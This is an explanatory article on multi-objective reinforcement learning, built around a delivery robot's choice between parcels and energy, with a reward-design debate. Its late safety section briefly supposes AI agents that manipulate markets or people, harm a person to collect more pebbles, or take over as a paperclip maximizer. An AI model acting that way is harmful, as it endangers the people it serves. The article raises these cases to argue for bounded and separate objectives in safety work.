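| Chebyshev distance, weights 1 and 5 | C | D |
| Product of gains over the old robot | C | C |

Lexicographic orders, targets, caps and products give the same result after energy is converted from kWh to megajoules, as long as any energy target or cap is converted too. Converting the energy savings multiplies every route's product by 3.6, so the ranking stays the same. With Chebyshev distance, the engineer would also have to divide the energy weight by 3.6. This is easy to forget because a weight of 5 looks like a plain number, whereas a cap of "5" obviously needs a unit. Forgetting to convert the cap would also change the result, since 5 megajoules is about 1.4 kWh and only route D uses less.

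Max-min has no weight to adjust, and it is the most sensitive of these rules to the choice of unit. With energy measured in watt-hours, it would select B, so each of the three energy units leads to a different route. Max-min works best when the objectives are the same kind of quantity, like the irrigation deficits of Egypt and Sudan in the Nile problem.

The product rule avoids weights, but its result depends on the baseline. If the old robot had used its 6.5 kWh and delivered nothing, the products would be 15 for B, 30 for C and 55 for D, and D would win.

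### When one reward can replace a rule

Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markovian reward function, one that depends only on the current state and action, can express a rule like these. To express the rule, the reward must rank all policies, including stochastic ones, exactly as the rule does. Their Theorem 1 covers rules that depend only on the policies' value vectors. It states that if no weighted sum of the original rewards ranks policies as the rule does, no other Markovian reward over the same states and actions does either.

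The proof uses x(s, a), the expected numbers of visits used to show why the value vectors of stochastic policies form a convex set. Under any reward, a policy's value is a linear function of x. If two policies have the same value on every objective, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal values. Starting from a policy that tries every action, a small change to x in any direction the process allows gives another valid policy. So across the whole space of possible x, the single reward's value can't change unless the value of some objective changes. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the objectives' values.

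A weighted sum with any λ above 4 selects D, as does the rule that puts energy first, and any λ above 10 ranks all four routes in the same order as the rule (D, C, B, A). But the theorem's condition is demanding because it also covers random choices between routes. Suppose one robot takes C on 99.75 per cent of days and D on the rest, averaging 4.99 kWh and just under 20 parcels. Another takes B on 80 per cent of days and D on the rest, averaging 5 kWh and 26 parcels. The rule ranks the first robot higher because it uses less energy, but a weighted sum does so only if λ is above about 603. If the difference in energy were 0.001 kWh, λ would have to be above about 6,000. The required λ keeps growing as the difference shrinks, so no single λ is large enough for all such pairs.

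Skalse and Abate use the theorem to show that the same is true of targets, constraints and max-min, except in degenerate cases. For example, max-min reduces to a single reward if one objective is the lowest for every policy, as energy was before the switch to gains.

Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as a version of a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi considered a group whose members each have a utility for every possible outcome, and assumed that the group ranks lotteries over those outcomes by the average of its own utility function. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member's average utility is the same under both, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the outcomes are sequences of states and actions, the members are the objectives, and the group's utility is the return from the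 single reward. Harsanyi's proof assumes finitely many outcomes and covers all possible lotteries over them. An agent can face infinitely many sequences and can produce only the lotteries that some policy leads to, so Skalse and Abate needed a new proof.

Neither theorem shows that people should use weighted sums. Harsanyi assumes that the group maximizes an average utility, and Skalse and Abate assume that a single reward reproduces the ranking. An owner whose preferences don't fit a weighted sum can reject these assumptions. The theorems also don't supply the weights, which depend on the scale of each member's utility or each objective's reward.

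### Matching only the best policy

The problem is much easier if the reward only has to make the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can be the unique best policy under some reward, such as one that is 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. An engineer could select C this way, but would have to know in advance that C is the right route.

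Random choices are the exception because no Markovian reward can make a particular mixture of actions the only best policy. If two actions in a state are both optimal, any mixture of them is optimal too. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Similarly, no such reward can make the robot choose B on exactly 80 per cent of days and D on the rest.

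Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking of policies more informative because agents in complex tasks rarely find the best policy. A reward with the right optimum may still rank two imperfect policies wrongly, and training may end at the worse one. This is a good reason to care about more than the optimum, but it doesn't show that a reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly. An approximate reward might be good enough, and they leave open how much an agent could lose by using one.

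Theorem 1 doesn't cover rules that judge each run separately, such as a cap for every shift when traffic is random. For single runs, Skalse and Abate show separately that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For instance, no reward over the same states and actions can make the return equal the logarithm of the original return. An owner who values each extra parcel less than the one before therefore can't express that preference by changing the reward alone.

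The engineer can avoid this limit by adding the parcels delivered and the energy used so far to the robot's state. The engineer can then give the whole reward at the end of the shift, for example one point per parcel if the robot used at most 5 kWh and nothing otherwise. This is a single Markovian reward over the larger set of states. (The conditioned length reward that Liu and colleagues used for language models also depends on the result of the whole answer.) But the robot has to learn what to do for every combination of position, parcels and energy, and it gets no feedback until the end of the shift.

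### The exchange rate behind a cap

Suppose the owner caps the robot's average energy at 5 kWh instead of the energy of each shift. The robot can then take B on 80 per cent of days and D on the rest, which averages 26 parcels. To find this policy, an engineer can turn the cap into a penalty and maximize

parcels − λ × (energy − 5).

The penalty is zero or negative for any policy that satisfies the cap, so the highest score at any λ is at least as large as the most parcels the robot can deliver within the cap. This score is 27 at λ = 3 (from B), 26 at λ = 4 and 30 at λ = 5 (from D). The lowest of these is 26, and the mixture of B and D achieves it. The value λ = 4 is called the Lagrange multiplier of the cap.

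The multiplier is an exchange rate between parcels and energy. It is 4 parcels per kilowatt-hour for any cap between 1 and 6 kWh, so raising the cap by 0.1 kWh in that range lets the robot deliver 0.4 more parcels on average. It is 2.5 between 6 and 10 kWh, and zero above 10. An owner who sets a cap of 5 kWh therefore gives up 4 parcels to save the last kilowatt-hour, even if they haven't considered that trade-off. If a kilowatt-hour is worth only 2 parcels to the owner, and the cap doesn't reflect a physical limit, the owner should raise it to 10 kWh.

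No such multiplier exists for a cap on every shift. The best single route within the cap is C, which delivers 20 parcels. For every λ, the highest-scoring route scores at least 26. At λ = 4, B and D both score 26, while C scores 20.

An algorithm can find the multiplier λ by raising it when the robot uses more than 5 kWh and lowering it when the robot uses less, in proportion to the difference. The robot takes B when λ is below 4, which puts it 1 kWh over the cap, and D when λ is above 4, which puts it 4 kWh under. Each shift on D lowers λ by four times as much as a shift on B raises it, so in the long run the robot takes B four times as often as D. Its average energy use over training meets the cap, but an engineer who keeps only the last policy ends up with B or D.

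Other rules also lead to mixtures of B and D when they apply to averages. The next table uses the same baseline and ideal point as before.

| Rule applied to averages | Days on B | Average parcels | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min of gains, in kWh | 14% | 12.8 | 1.7 kWh |
| Max-min of gains, in megajoules | 47% | 19.4 | 3.3 kWh |
| Product of gains | 50% | 20 | 3.5 kWh |
| Cap of 5 kWh | 80% | 26 | 5 kWh |
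| Chebyshev distance, weights 1 and 3.5 | 80% | 26 | 5 kWh |

All five policies are optimal for the weighted sum at λ = 4, so telling the robot that a kilowatt-hour is worth 4 parcels wouldn't determine which one it follows.

Park and colleagues found the same problem with max-min. They show that the best achievable value of the lowest objective equals the lowest optimal weighted score over all weights that sum to 1. An algorithm can therefore search for the weights that minimize the optimal weighted score. For the robot's gains in kilowatt-hours, these weights are 0.2 on parcels and 0.8 on energy, which is again λ = 4, and the score is 4.8. B and D both have this score, but their lowest gains are only 0.5 and 2, while the mixture in the table gains 4.8 on both objectives.

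They fix this by adding an entropy bonus, which makes the policy for given weights unique. In their example with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), an agent with equal weights takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2α))), where α is the strength of the bonus. With α = 0.1 this is 49.8 per cent, close to the even split that max-min requires. The remaining probability goes to the third action.

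### Why vector Q-learning fails

Q-learning's target, the current reward plus the value of the best next action, works for a weighted sum because the score of a whole run is the sum of the scores of its parts. Caps and max-min don't have this property. If each half of a shift uses 3 kWh, each half meets a 5 kWh cap, but the whole shift exceeds it. Under max-min, which scores a run by its lowest total, a run that earns (3, 0) and then (0, 3) scores 3, although each part alone scores 0.

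The best next action can therefore depend on past rewards. A robot that has used 4 kWh should choose differently from one that has used 2 kWh at the same junction. With rules like these, Q-learning on value vectors usually includes the rewards received so far in the state and applies the rule to the totals of past and expected future rewards.

*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a small problem called Space Traders. A ship takes a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. For each flight it can go directly, go indirectly or teleport, which differ in speed and risk. The agent should make the trip as fast as possible while succeeding at least 88 per cent of the time. The best of the nine possible plans is to fly out directly and return indirectly.

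In 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes each, the agent ended with this plan, direct out and indirect back, only once. It usually learned the reverse, which is just as safe but slower. When the agent reaches the other planet, it has already survived the first flight, and its record does not include the risk it took. A direct return flight is safe enough on its own and faster than an indirect one, so the agent always chooses it. The whole trip is then safe enough only if the outward flight is indirect. To find the faster plan, the agent would have to take into account the trips that failed on the way out when it chooses its return flight.

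Ding and colleagues tried to fix this in three ways. First, they gave the agent a reward of −1 whenever the ship was lost, so that the rewards reflected the risk of the first flight. With a learning rate that fell to zero during training, all 20 runs found the best plan. But when they added an extra stop to the direct outward flight, which delayed the penalty, the agent went back to the slower plan. Second, they had the agent keep statistics on how often it reached each state and what happened in the other episodes. This worked in all 20 runs on the original problem, but failed when they changed the flight times so that the reverse plan became the best one. Third, they had the agent choose one of the nine complete plans at the start of each trip. This found the best plan in all but one run across all the versions, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states. With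 three actions, two states allow nine plans and ten states allow 59,049.

Random outcomes also make the estimates noisy, and noise matters more with a threshold than with a weighted sum. Suppose a new route delivers 28 parcels and uses 5.1 kWh, but the robot's estimate of the energy is 0.2 kWh too low. With a weighted sum at λ = 3, the robot loses at most 0.6 points from this error. With a battery that holds only 5 kWh, it would choose the new route over C, run out of energy before the end and lose the 20 parcels C would have delivered. In Space Traders, even choosing between complete plans often failed when the learning rate stayed constant. In one run, several lucky trips in a row made flying directly both ways look safe enough for a while, although that plan misses the 88 per cent threshold.

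Averaging vectors causes another problem, which Vamplew and colleagues described in 2024 as value interference. Suppose the robot can turn right for route C, or left towards a second junction where B and D separate. During training, it takes B after 60 per cent of left turns and D after the rest. The learned value of turning left is then 22 parcels for 4 kWh. This satisfies the 5 kWh cap and beats C, so the robot turns left. But neither route gives this result, because B breaks the cap and D delivers only 10 parcels. Weighted sums don't have this problem, since scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the scores.

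These results come from tiny problems and one kind of threshold rule, so they don't show how often such failures happen in practice. But Ding and colleagues expect the failures to be worse in larger problems, because neural networks add their own errors. They also warn against extending weight-conditioned networks by replacing the weights in the input with the settings of a non-linear rule, such as a cap. They expect this to fail in random environments for the same reasons.

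### Improving the whole policy at once

Policy gradient methods avoid local decisions by adjusting all of the policy's parameters at once. Skalse and Abate suggest using them for any rule that is a smooth function u of the value vector. By the chain rule, the direction in which to change the policy is

∇u = (∂u/∂V₁)∇V₁ + (∂u/∂V₂)∇V₂ + ….

Each update therefore follows a weighted sum, but the weights depend on how well the current policy performs. For the product of gains, the exchange rate is the gain in parcels divided by the saving in energy. If the robot always takes B, the rate is 44 parcels per kilowatt-hour, so the update pushes it to save energy. If it always takes D, the rate is 0.36 and the update pushes it to deliver more. At an even split between B and D, the gains are 12 parcels and 3 kWh, so the rate is 4 and the update favours neither option. Skalse and Abate only sketch this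 approach, but they give smooth approximations that would extend it to max-min and to counting targets.

Qiu and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee for Chebyshev distance. This distance is hard to minimize directly because its maximum has a sharp corner where the two largest weighted shortfalls are equal. They rewrite the problem as a game with three parts. The first searches for the best achievable value of each objective, which the ideal point requires. The second shifts importance towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, and the third improves the policy under the current importances. The algorithm alternates between these steps and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions.

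The number of episodes the algorithm needs to get within ε of the best distance grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. In another version, the agent explores once without any weights and can then compute a policy for any weights from the same data. Qiu and colleagues' algorithms work only for stochastic policies, and they leave an efficient method for deterministic policies as an open question.

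*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distance in an algorithm called MOCHA, for policies with adjustable parameters such as neural networks. MOCHA learns a value function for each objective, then combines the objectives' gradients so that the update tends to improve all of them and reduce the Chebyshev distance. With suitable learning rates, the amount of data it needs also grows roughly as 1/ε². The guarantee covers only Pareto-stationary policies, which no small change can improve on every objective at once. Even the useless route E could qualify if every small deviation from it made the drive worse on some objective. Hairi and colleagues accept this weaker goal because, for such policies, finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal one is computationally intractable in general. They report that MOCHA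 clearly outperformed other methods on KuaiRand, a large set of records from a short-video platform, where the objectives include watch time, likes and comments.

### Fairness between people

When each objective is the benefit to a different person, the owner may want to balance the total benefit against the benefit to the worst-off person. The generalized Gini function sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and gives the lowest one the largest weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, benefits of 2 and 10 score 2.8, and benefits of 5 and 6 score 5.1, regardless of which person gets the larger benefit.

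*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains a single network for many sets of such weights. It argues that fair policies under this function always belong to the convex coverage set, so methods designed for linear weights can find them. This is true if the agent can mix policies at random, because the achievable value vectors then form a convex set, but it isn't true of single routes. If the robot's gains are measured in parcels and megajoules, Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 6.1 for C and 3.8 for both B and D, yet C isn't in the convex coverage set.

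Siddique and colleagues also show that fairness can improve if the policy takes past rewards into account or chooses actions at random. An agent that keeps track of what each person has received can make up for an earlier imbalance. Their methods produced fairer results than earlier methods in three test domains.

### Finding every deterministic trade-off

An owner who can't yet name a cap or a baseline may want to see every available route, including C. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents IPRO, an algorithm that finds the whole Pareto front, including the unsupported policies. It repeatedly runs a single-objective learner to look for a policy that beats a given reference point on every objective, and uses each result to rule out part of the remaining space.

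For the robot, IPRO would start with the best route for each objective, A and D. It would then search for a route that delivers more than 10 parcels using less than 10 kWh. Suppose the learner returns C. IPRO would next search on either side of C. No route delivers more than 10 parcels using less than 5 kWh, so IPRO would rule out that region. The search for more than 20 parcels using less than 10 kWh would return B. Two more searches, between C and B and between B and A, would find nothing, and IPRO would stop after five searches.

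The learner answers each request by maximizing an augmented Chebyshev function centered on the reference point. Röpke and colleagues prove that, if the learner always answers correctly, IPRO gets within any chosen tolerance of the complete front after finitely many requests. They also bound the distance to any undiscovered policy after each request. A neural network can't guarantee correct answers, so IPRO corrects its record when a later result contradicts an earlier one. In their experiments, IPRO matched or outperformed methods that rely on extra assumptions, such as a convex front or a deterministic environment.

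The number of requests grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the range of each objective is 30 times the tolerance, the worst case is 59 requests for two objectives, 2,611 for three and about 3.8 million for five. The same tolerance also applies to every objective, so units matter again. For the robot, a tolerance of 1 means one parcel and one kilowatt-hour, and the worst case is 38 requests. With energy in watt-hours, it means one parcel and one watt-hour, and the worst case is 9,029 requests. Dividing each objective by its range would make the number of requests independent of the unit, but the ranges would then determine how precisely the algorithm searches each objective.

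## Should objectives stay separate, or is one scalar reward enough?

Caps, targets and products of gains can all select route C, but each still ranks the robot's routes. If the owner needs a ranking anyway, an engineer might look for a single reward that produces it. The best-known dispute about this began with a 2021 paper arguing that a scalar reward, a single number, is enough for every kind of intelligence.

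### The case for one number

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that abilities such as perception, language and social skill arise because they help an agent maximize its reward. A squirrel that only wants to be less hungry has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce such abilities if the environment is rich enough. For example, an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and found a company to collect as many as possible.

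Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton say little about multiple objectives in *Reward is enough*. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities. They also list multi-objective learning among several specialized versions of the reinforcement learning problem. In their view, solutions to specialized problems usually don't generalize, while a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Sutton was blunter in 2015, according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. They report that he said after one of their talks that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

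Sutton also proposed the older reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own claim, which is about where abilities come from. A pebble reward might produce a very capable agent with a goal that nobody wants, so the inability of weights to select route C is not evidence against their claim. Their claim is hard to test, and TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague that it is almost meaningless. The reward hypothesis matters more for someone choosing rewards for a delivery robot.

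### Weighted sums and other single numbers

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They point out that linear weights can't select policies in concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also reverse the argument about generality. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors can handle scalars, while turning a vector into a scalar loses information.

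They are right about weighted sums, but a weighted sum is only one way to get a single number. A rule that counts a shift's parcels only if the robot uses at most 5 kWh also gives a single number, and it selects C. Additivity fails here because the value of a delivery depends on how much energy the robot uses over the whole shift.

The LessWrong post accepts that a single reward can express such a rule, but notes a third drawback besides late feedback and the need to track totals. The agent can only learn to maximize the average utility of single runs, not the utility of the average totals.

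An engineer can avoid the long wait for a reward, though not the other two drawbacks. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step causes. The robot would then earn 1 point when it delivers each parcel. If it crossed 5 kWh after 25 parcels, it would immediately lose 25 points and earn nothing for later deliveries. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the utility of the shift.

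### What a single reward requires

Bowling and colleagues also give the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

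If preferences meet these four conditions, each history has a utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. That utility may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which becomes the discount factor for that step.

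| Owner's preference | Condition it breaks | Single reward with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exchange rate | None | Parcels minus λ times energy, at every step |
| Cap of 5 kWh on every shift | Temporal indifference | One that also depends on the totals so far |
| Cap of 5 kWh on the average | Independence, continuity | None |
| Most parcels, with energy as a tie-break | Continuity | None |
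| No view on B against D | Completeness | None |

The cap on every shift violates the fifth condition because earlier steps can reverse a preference. At the start of a shift, 10 parcels for 3 kWh are better than 4 parcels for 1 kWh. If the robot has already used 3 kWh, only the first option exceeds the cap. Adding the running totals to the state solves this.

A cap on the average is harder to replace. An owner with this cap prefers D to B, because B uses 6 kWh. Mixing D equally with itself still gives D, with 10 parcels. A coin flip between B and D averages 20 parcels for 3.5 kWh, so the owner now prefers the option that contains B, which violates independence. Continuity fails too. The owner ranks C above D and D above B, so continuity requires some mixture of C and B to be exactly as good as D. But any mixture that includes B uses more than 5 kWh on average and is worse than D, while C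 alone is better than D.

A company with a monthly energy allowance would reasonably have these preferences. If the engineer treats the whole month as a single history, the allowance becomes a cap on the energy used in that history, and the first four conditions hold again. The robot's state must then include the date and the energy used so far that month.

Vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but Bowling and colleagues point out that the additional goals always violate at least one of their five conditions. An owner who accepts all five therefore needs only one scalar reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that this reward must be a weighted sum of parcels and energy if the owner's ranking depends only on the value vectors, but otherwise it need not be.

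A proof that a reward exists does not help an engineer find it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a reward can express a given task and, if so, construct that reward. But the algorithms need an exact description of the task, which the owner of a delivery robot, for example, may not have.

### Who makes the trade-off, and when

The disagreement is partly about when to combine the objectives into a single number. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that the user's utility is ultimately a single number, but argue that settling on that number when the agent has to learn is sometimes impossible, undesirable or infeasible.

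Hayes and colleagues make five complaints about the usual routine, in which engineers adjust a scalar reward until the agent behaves acceptably. Nine of the twelve people who wrote the reply to Silver and colleagues also worked on this guide, so the two works are not independent. The complaints are that:

- the search is semi-blind, because designers see only some of the possible policies;
- engineers make decisions that belong to other people;
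- the agent's choices become hard to explain;
- additive rewards can't represent every preference;
- preferences change, and the agent then needs retraining.

The complaint about additive rewards is correct, with the qualifications above. The complaint about blind search applies only if the engineer stops after trying too few values of λ. An engineer could use ordinary single-reward algorithms to train 20 robots with 20 values of λ, then show the owner each robot's parcel count and energy use. The owner would see the alternatives, except for unsupported ones such as C. This only requires recording the results on each objective separately.

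The complaint about who decides is stronger. Keeping parcels and energy separate doesn't remove the trade-off, because somebody still has to pick a route. An owner who picks B has put it above A and D, which is what a λ between 2.5 and 4 would have done. But the owner makes the choice instead of the engineer, and makes it after seeing what each route delivers. For a dam, the person choosing might be a minister who answers to farmers and to people living by the lake. Vamplew and colleagues add that engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for the system once it is in use.

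Engineers still have a lot of influence under this arrangement because they choose what to measure and which policies to show. If their algorithm returns only a convex coverage set, the owner never learns that C exists. People also make mistakes when they choose between real options, as Baron's participants did when the value they put on an hour changed with the form of the question.

The set of options can also become too large to review. If people can distinguish ten levels of each objective, a Pareto front can contain at most 10 different results with two objectives, 75 with three and 6,000 with five. Comparing 6,000 dam policies one by one is impractical, so somebody has to filter them, which requires information about preferences. The owner can provide it by choosing between a few pairs of options, but this brings back some of the early questions that keeping objectives separate was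 supposed to avoid.

According to the LessWrong post, multi-objective learning also usually takes more computation than learning from one reward, and the difference grows with the number of objectives. The post described multi-objective algorithms as less thoroughly optimized, and estimated that the field made up less than 1 per cent of reinforcement learning research.

Under the post, a reader asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels. The reply said that one reward covering everything that matters is very hard to write, that the agent would find it hard or impossible to learn the best trade-off from it, and that the agent can't learn about rewards it doesn't receive. The first point doesn't remove the difficulty, because the designer has to supply a utility function instead of a complicated reward. The second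 depends on the utility function, because a single reward is easier to learn from when the exchange rate between objectives is fixed.

The third answer also supports the complaint about changing preferences. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns from one reward for travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, and must be retrained if fuel becomes much more expensive. A weight-conditioned policy avoids this, although formally it also maximizes a single reward, with the weights as part of what it observes. Separate rewards are useful in the stored data, because an engineer can rescore old drives for a new λ only if the robot recorded parcels and energy separately, which takes almost no extra storage.

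*Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a short summary of their reply, also proposes a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent learns the best policies for all possible utility functions, and someone selects one, perhaps with advice from users. An overseer then reviews what happened, together with the agent's explanation, and changes the objectives, the utility function or the set of policies. The overseer could be a person, another AI system or the agent itself, but if the agent reviews its own trade-offs, the people responsible no longer make the decision.

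### The vase and the dog

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the complaint about explanations with a household robot that has knocked over a vase. Its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has only one value for each action, it can report that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451, which doesn't explain its choice. If it had a separate value for each objective, it could report that swerving would have cut the probability of hitting the vase to almost zero but raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5 per cent.

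The owner can now tell two possible faults apart. The robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, a prediction error that calls for more data on dogs. Or the estimate may be right, but the owner may prefer a small chance of a harmless bump to a broken vase. In that case the utility function is wrong and needs different weights.

This benefit depends on separate estimates, which the robot can have while still acting on a weighted sum. For example, the network of Abels and colleagues estimates a value for each objective, then weights the values to choose an action. For the delivery robot at λ = 3, the explanation for choosing B over D would be that B delivers 20 more parcels and loses 15 points for using 5 more kilowatt-hours. A designer could add this explanation without changing the robot's behavior.

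The report's usefulness depends on its estimates. A value vector that averages over routes B and D describes a result that neither route gives. An owner who read it as a forecast for the day would be misled, even though the average was accurate.

### Drives in animals

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, sex and social contact rather than reproduction itself. Even salt involves several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and the concentration of the blood. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent something like a "common currency" for different rewards. But the value of each reward in that currency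 changes with the animal's condition, since food is worth more to a hungry animal.

Fixed weights on food and water can't represent a changing exchange rate, but a single reward can, because it can depend on the animal's state. Suppose the animal's discomfort is its hunger squared plus its thirst squared, and its reward is the reduction in discomfort. With hunger at 5 and thirst at 1, a meal that lowers hunger by 1 earns 9 points and a drink that lowers thirst by 1 earns 1 point. With the two levels reversed, the drink earns 9 points and the meal earns 1. A single reward can also handle different time scales in principle, because a sum of rewards over time can include both pain now and starvation next week.

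The biological evidence better supports the practical claim that separate signals make learning easier. An animal that enjoys the taste of a nutrient gets feedback at once, long before the nutrient affects its health. Vamplew and colleagues make this point themselves, and say that such practical advantages don't count against Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which is theoretical.

### Safety and unlimited rewards

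The pebble collector reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that even if one reward is enough to produce general intelligence, it isn't enough to produce intelligence that serves people. They want designers to add objectives such as safety and obeying the law. In a more everyday example, a software agent that trades the green electricity a household generates shouldn't manipulate the market or submit bluff bids, even if that would lower the household's bill.

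An agent that maximizes a weighted sum may still harm people even if the sum includes a safety objective. If harming a person subtracts 1 million points and each pebble adds 1 point, the agent will harm a person to collect 1,000,001 pebbles. Limiting the reward for pebbles prevents this particular trade. If n pebbles earn 1,000 × (1 − exp(−n/1,000)) points, the total stays below 1,000 points, so the harm is never worthwhile. Both versions use a single scalar reward, but the first is dangerous because its reward for pebbles can grow without limit.

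Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, developed functions for this purpose. They started from loss aversion, which gives a loss more weight than an equal gain, and max-min, which counts only the worst objective. A soft version of max-min also gives some credit for the other objectives. A simple function of this type converts a gain of x on an objective to ln(1 + x) and a loss of x to 1 − exp(x), then adds the results. The table applies it to the robot's gains over the older model, which delivered 8 parcels for 6.5 kWh.

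| Route | Extra parcels | Energy saved | Score with kWh | Score with megajoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | −3.5 kWh | −28.6 | about −297,000 |
| B | 22 | 0.5 kWh | 3.54 | 4.17 |
| C | 12 | 1.5 kWh | 3.48 | 4.42 |
| D | 2 | 5.5 kWh | 2.97 | 4.13 |

Route A scores worst because it uses more energy than the old robot. With energy in kilowatt-hours, A would have to deliver about 90 trillion extra parcels to make up for its 3.5 extra kilowatt-hours, compared with 10.5 extra parcels in a weighted sum at λ = 3. The function limits trade-offs, but the unit determines where that limit is, so B scores best with kilowatt-hours and C with megajoules.

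In the journal version, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested one of their functions, SFELLA, against earlier non-linear methods in small simulated tasks. SFELLA avoided some problems of a threshold-based method, and responded more to rewards than another method, MORE, while still avoiding losses. In one foraging task with a new resource that didn't run out, the SFELLA agent collected more of the new resource and lost very little of the old one. These tests covered only the easier part of the safety problem, where the objectives are known.

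A forum post by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert claims more broadly that when there are many objectives, each one acts as a safeguard against excessive pursuit of the others. For example, an agent told to satisfy people's preferences might manipulate them, but an objective for human autonomy would count against that. But keeping objectives separate guards only against harms that lower the score on at least one objective the designers included.

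Separate objectives help an agent recognize when it should ask for help. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, product damage and production. If the system can detect that it doesn't know which trade-off people want, it can leave the decision to a person or shut down safely. When there is no time for either, it has to act and report the case for review. A system that receives only the summed reward cannot detect that the decision depends on a trade-off nobody has considered.

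### Can the owner compare parcels with energy?

Some exchange rates may be unsettled because the two options can't be ranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this as an objection to the reward hypothesis. Completeness requires that any two options be ranked or judged equally good, yet it seems hard to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. The paper treats incomparable and incommensurable values as nearly the same problem.

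The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures their value, and incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Parcels and kilowatt-hours have no common unit, but an owner can still prefer B to D. If all the owner's preferences meet the first four conditions of Bowling and colleagues, a utility scale exists even though there was no common unit beforehand. The lack of a common unit therefore doesn't prevent us from using a single number.

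Chang also insists that things can only be compared in some respect. In a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, she notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in mass, length or some other respect. The question "Are parcels more important than energy?" doesn't specify a respect, but an owner might be able to answer "Which of these two routes is better for the business this month?"

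Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. (This is closer to what Chang calls incomparable.) Raz's test for such cases is now known as the small-improvement argument. Suppose the owner can't say whether B or D is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to B would make it better than D. B⁺, which delivers 31 parcels for the same 6 kWh, is clearly better than B. If the owner still can't rank B⁺ against D, then B and D weren't equally good.

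The owner's answers could have other explanations. The owner might not know which route is better, and a month of sales figures might settle it. John Broome has argued that "better than" may be vague in such cases, so that neither ranking is definitely true. Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. A terrible sculptor is clearly a worse artist than Mozart, and if we improve that sculptor in tiny steps, we eventually reach someone as good as Michelangelo. She thinks no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even if neither is better and they aren't equal.

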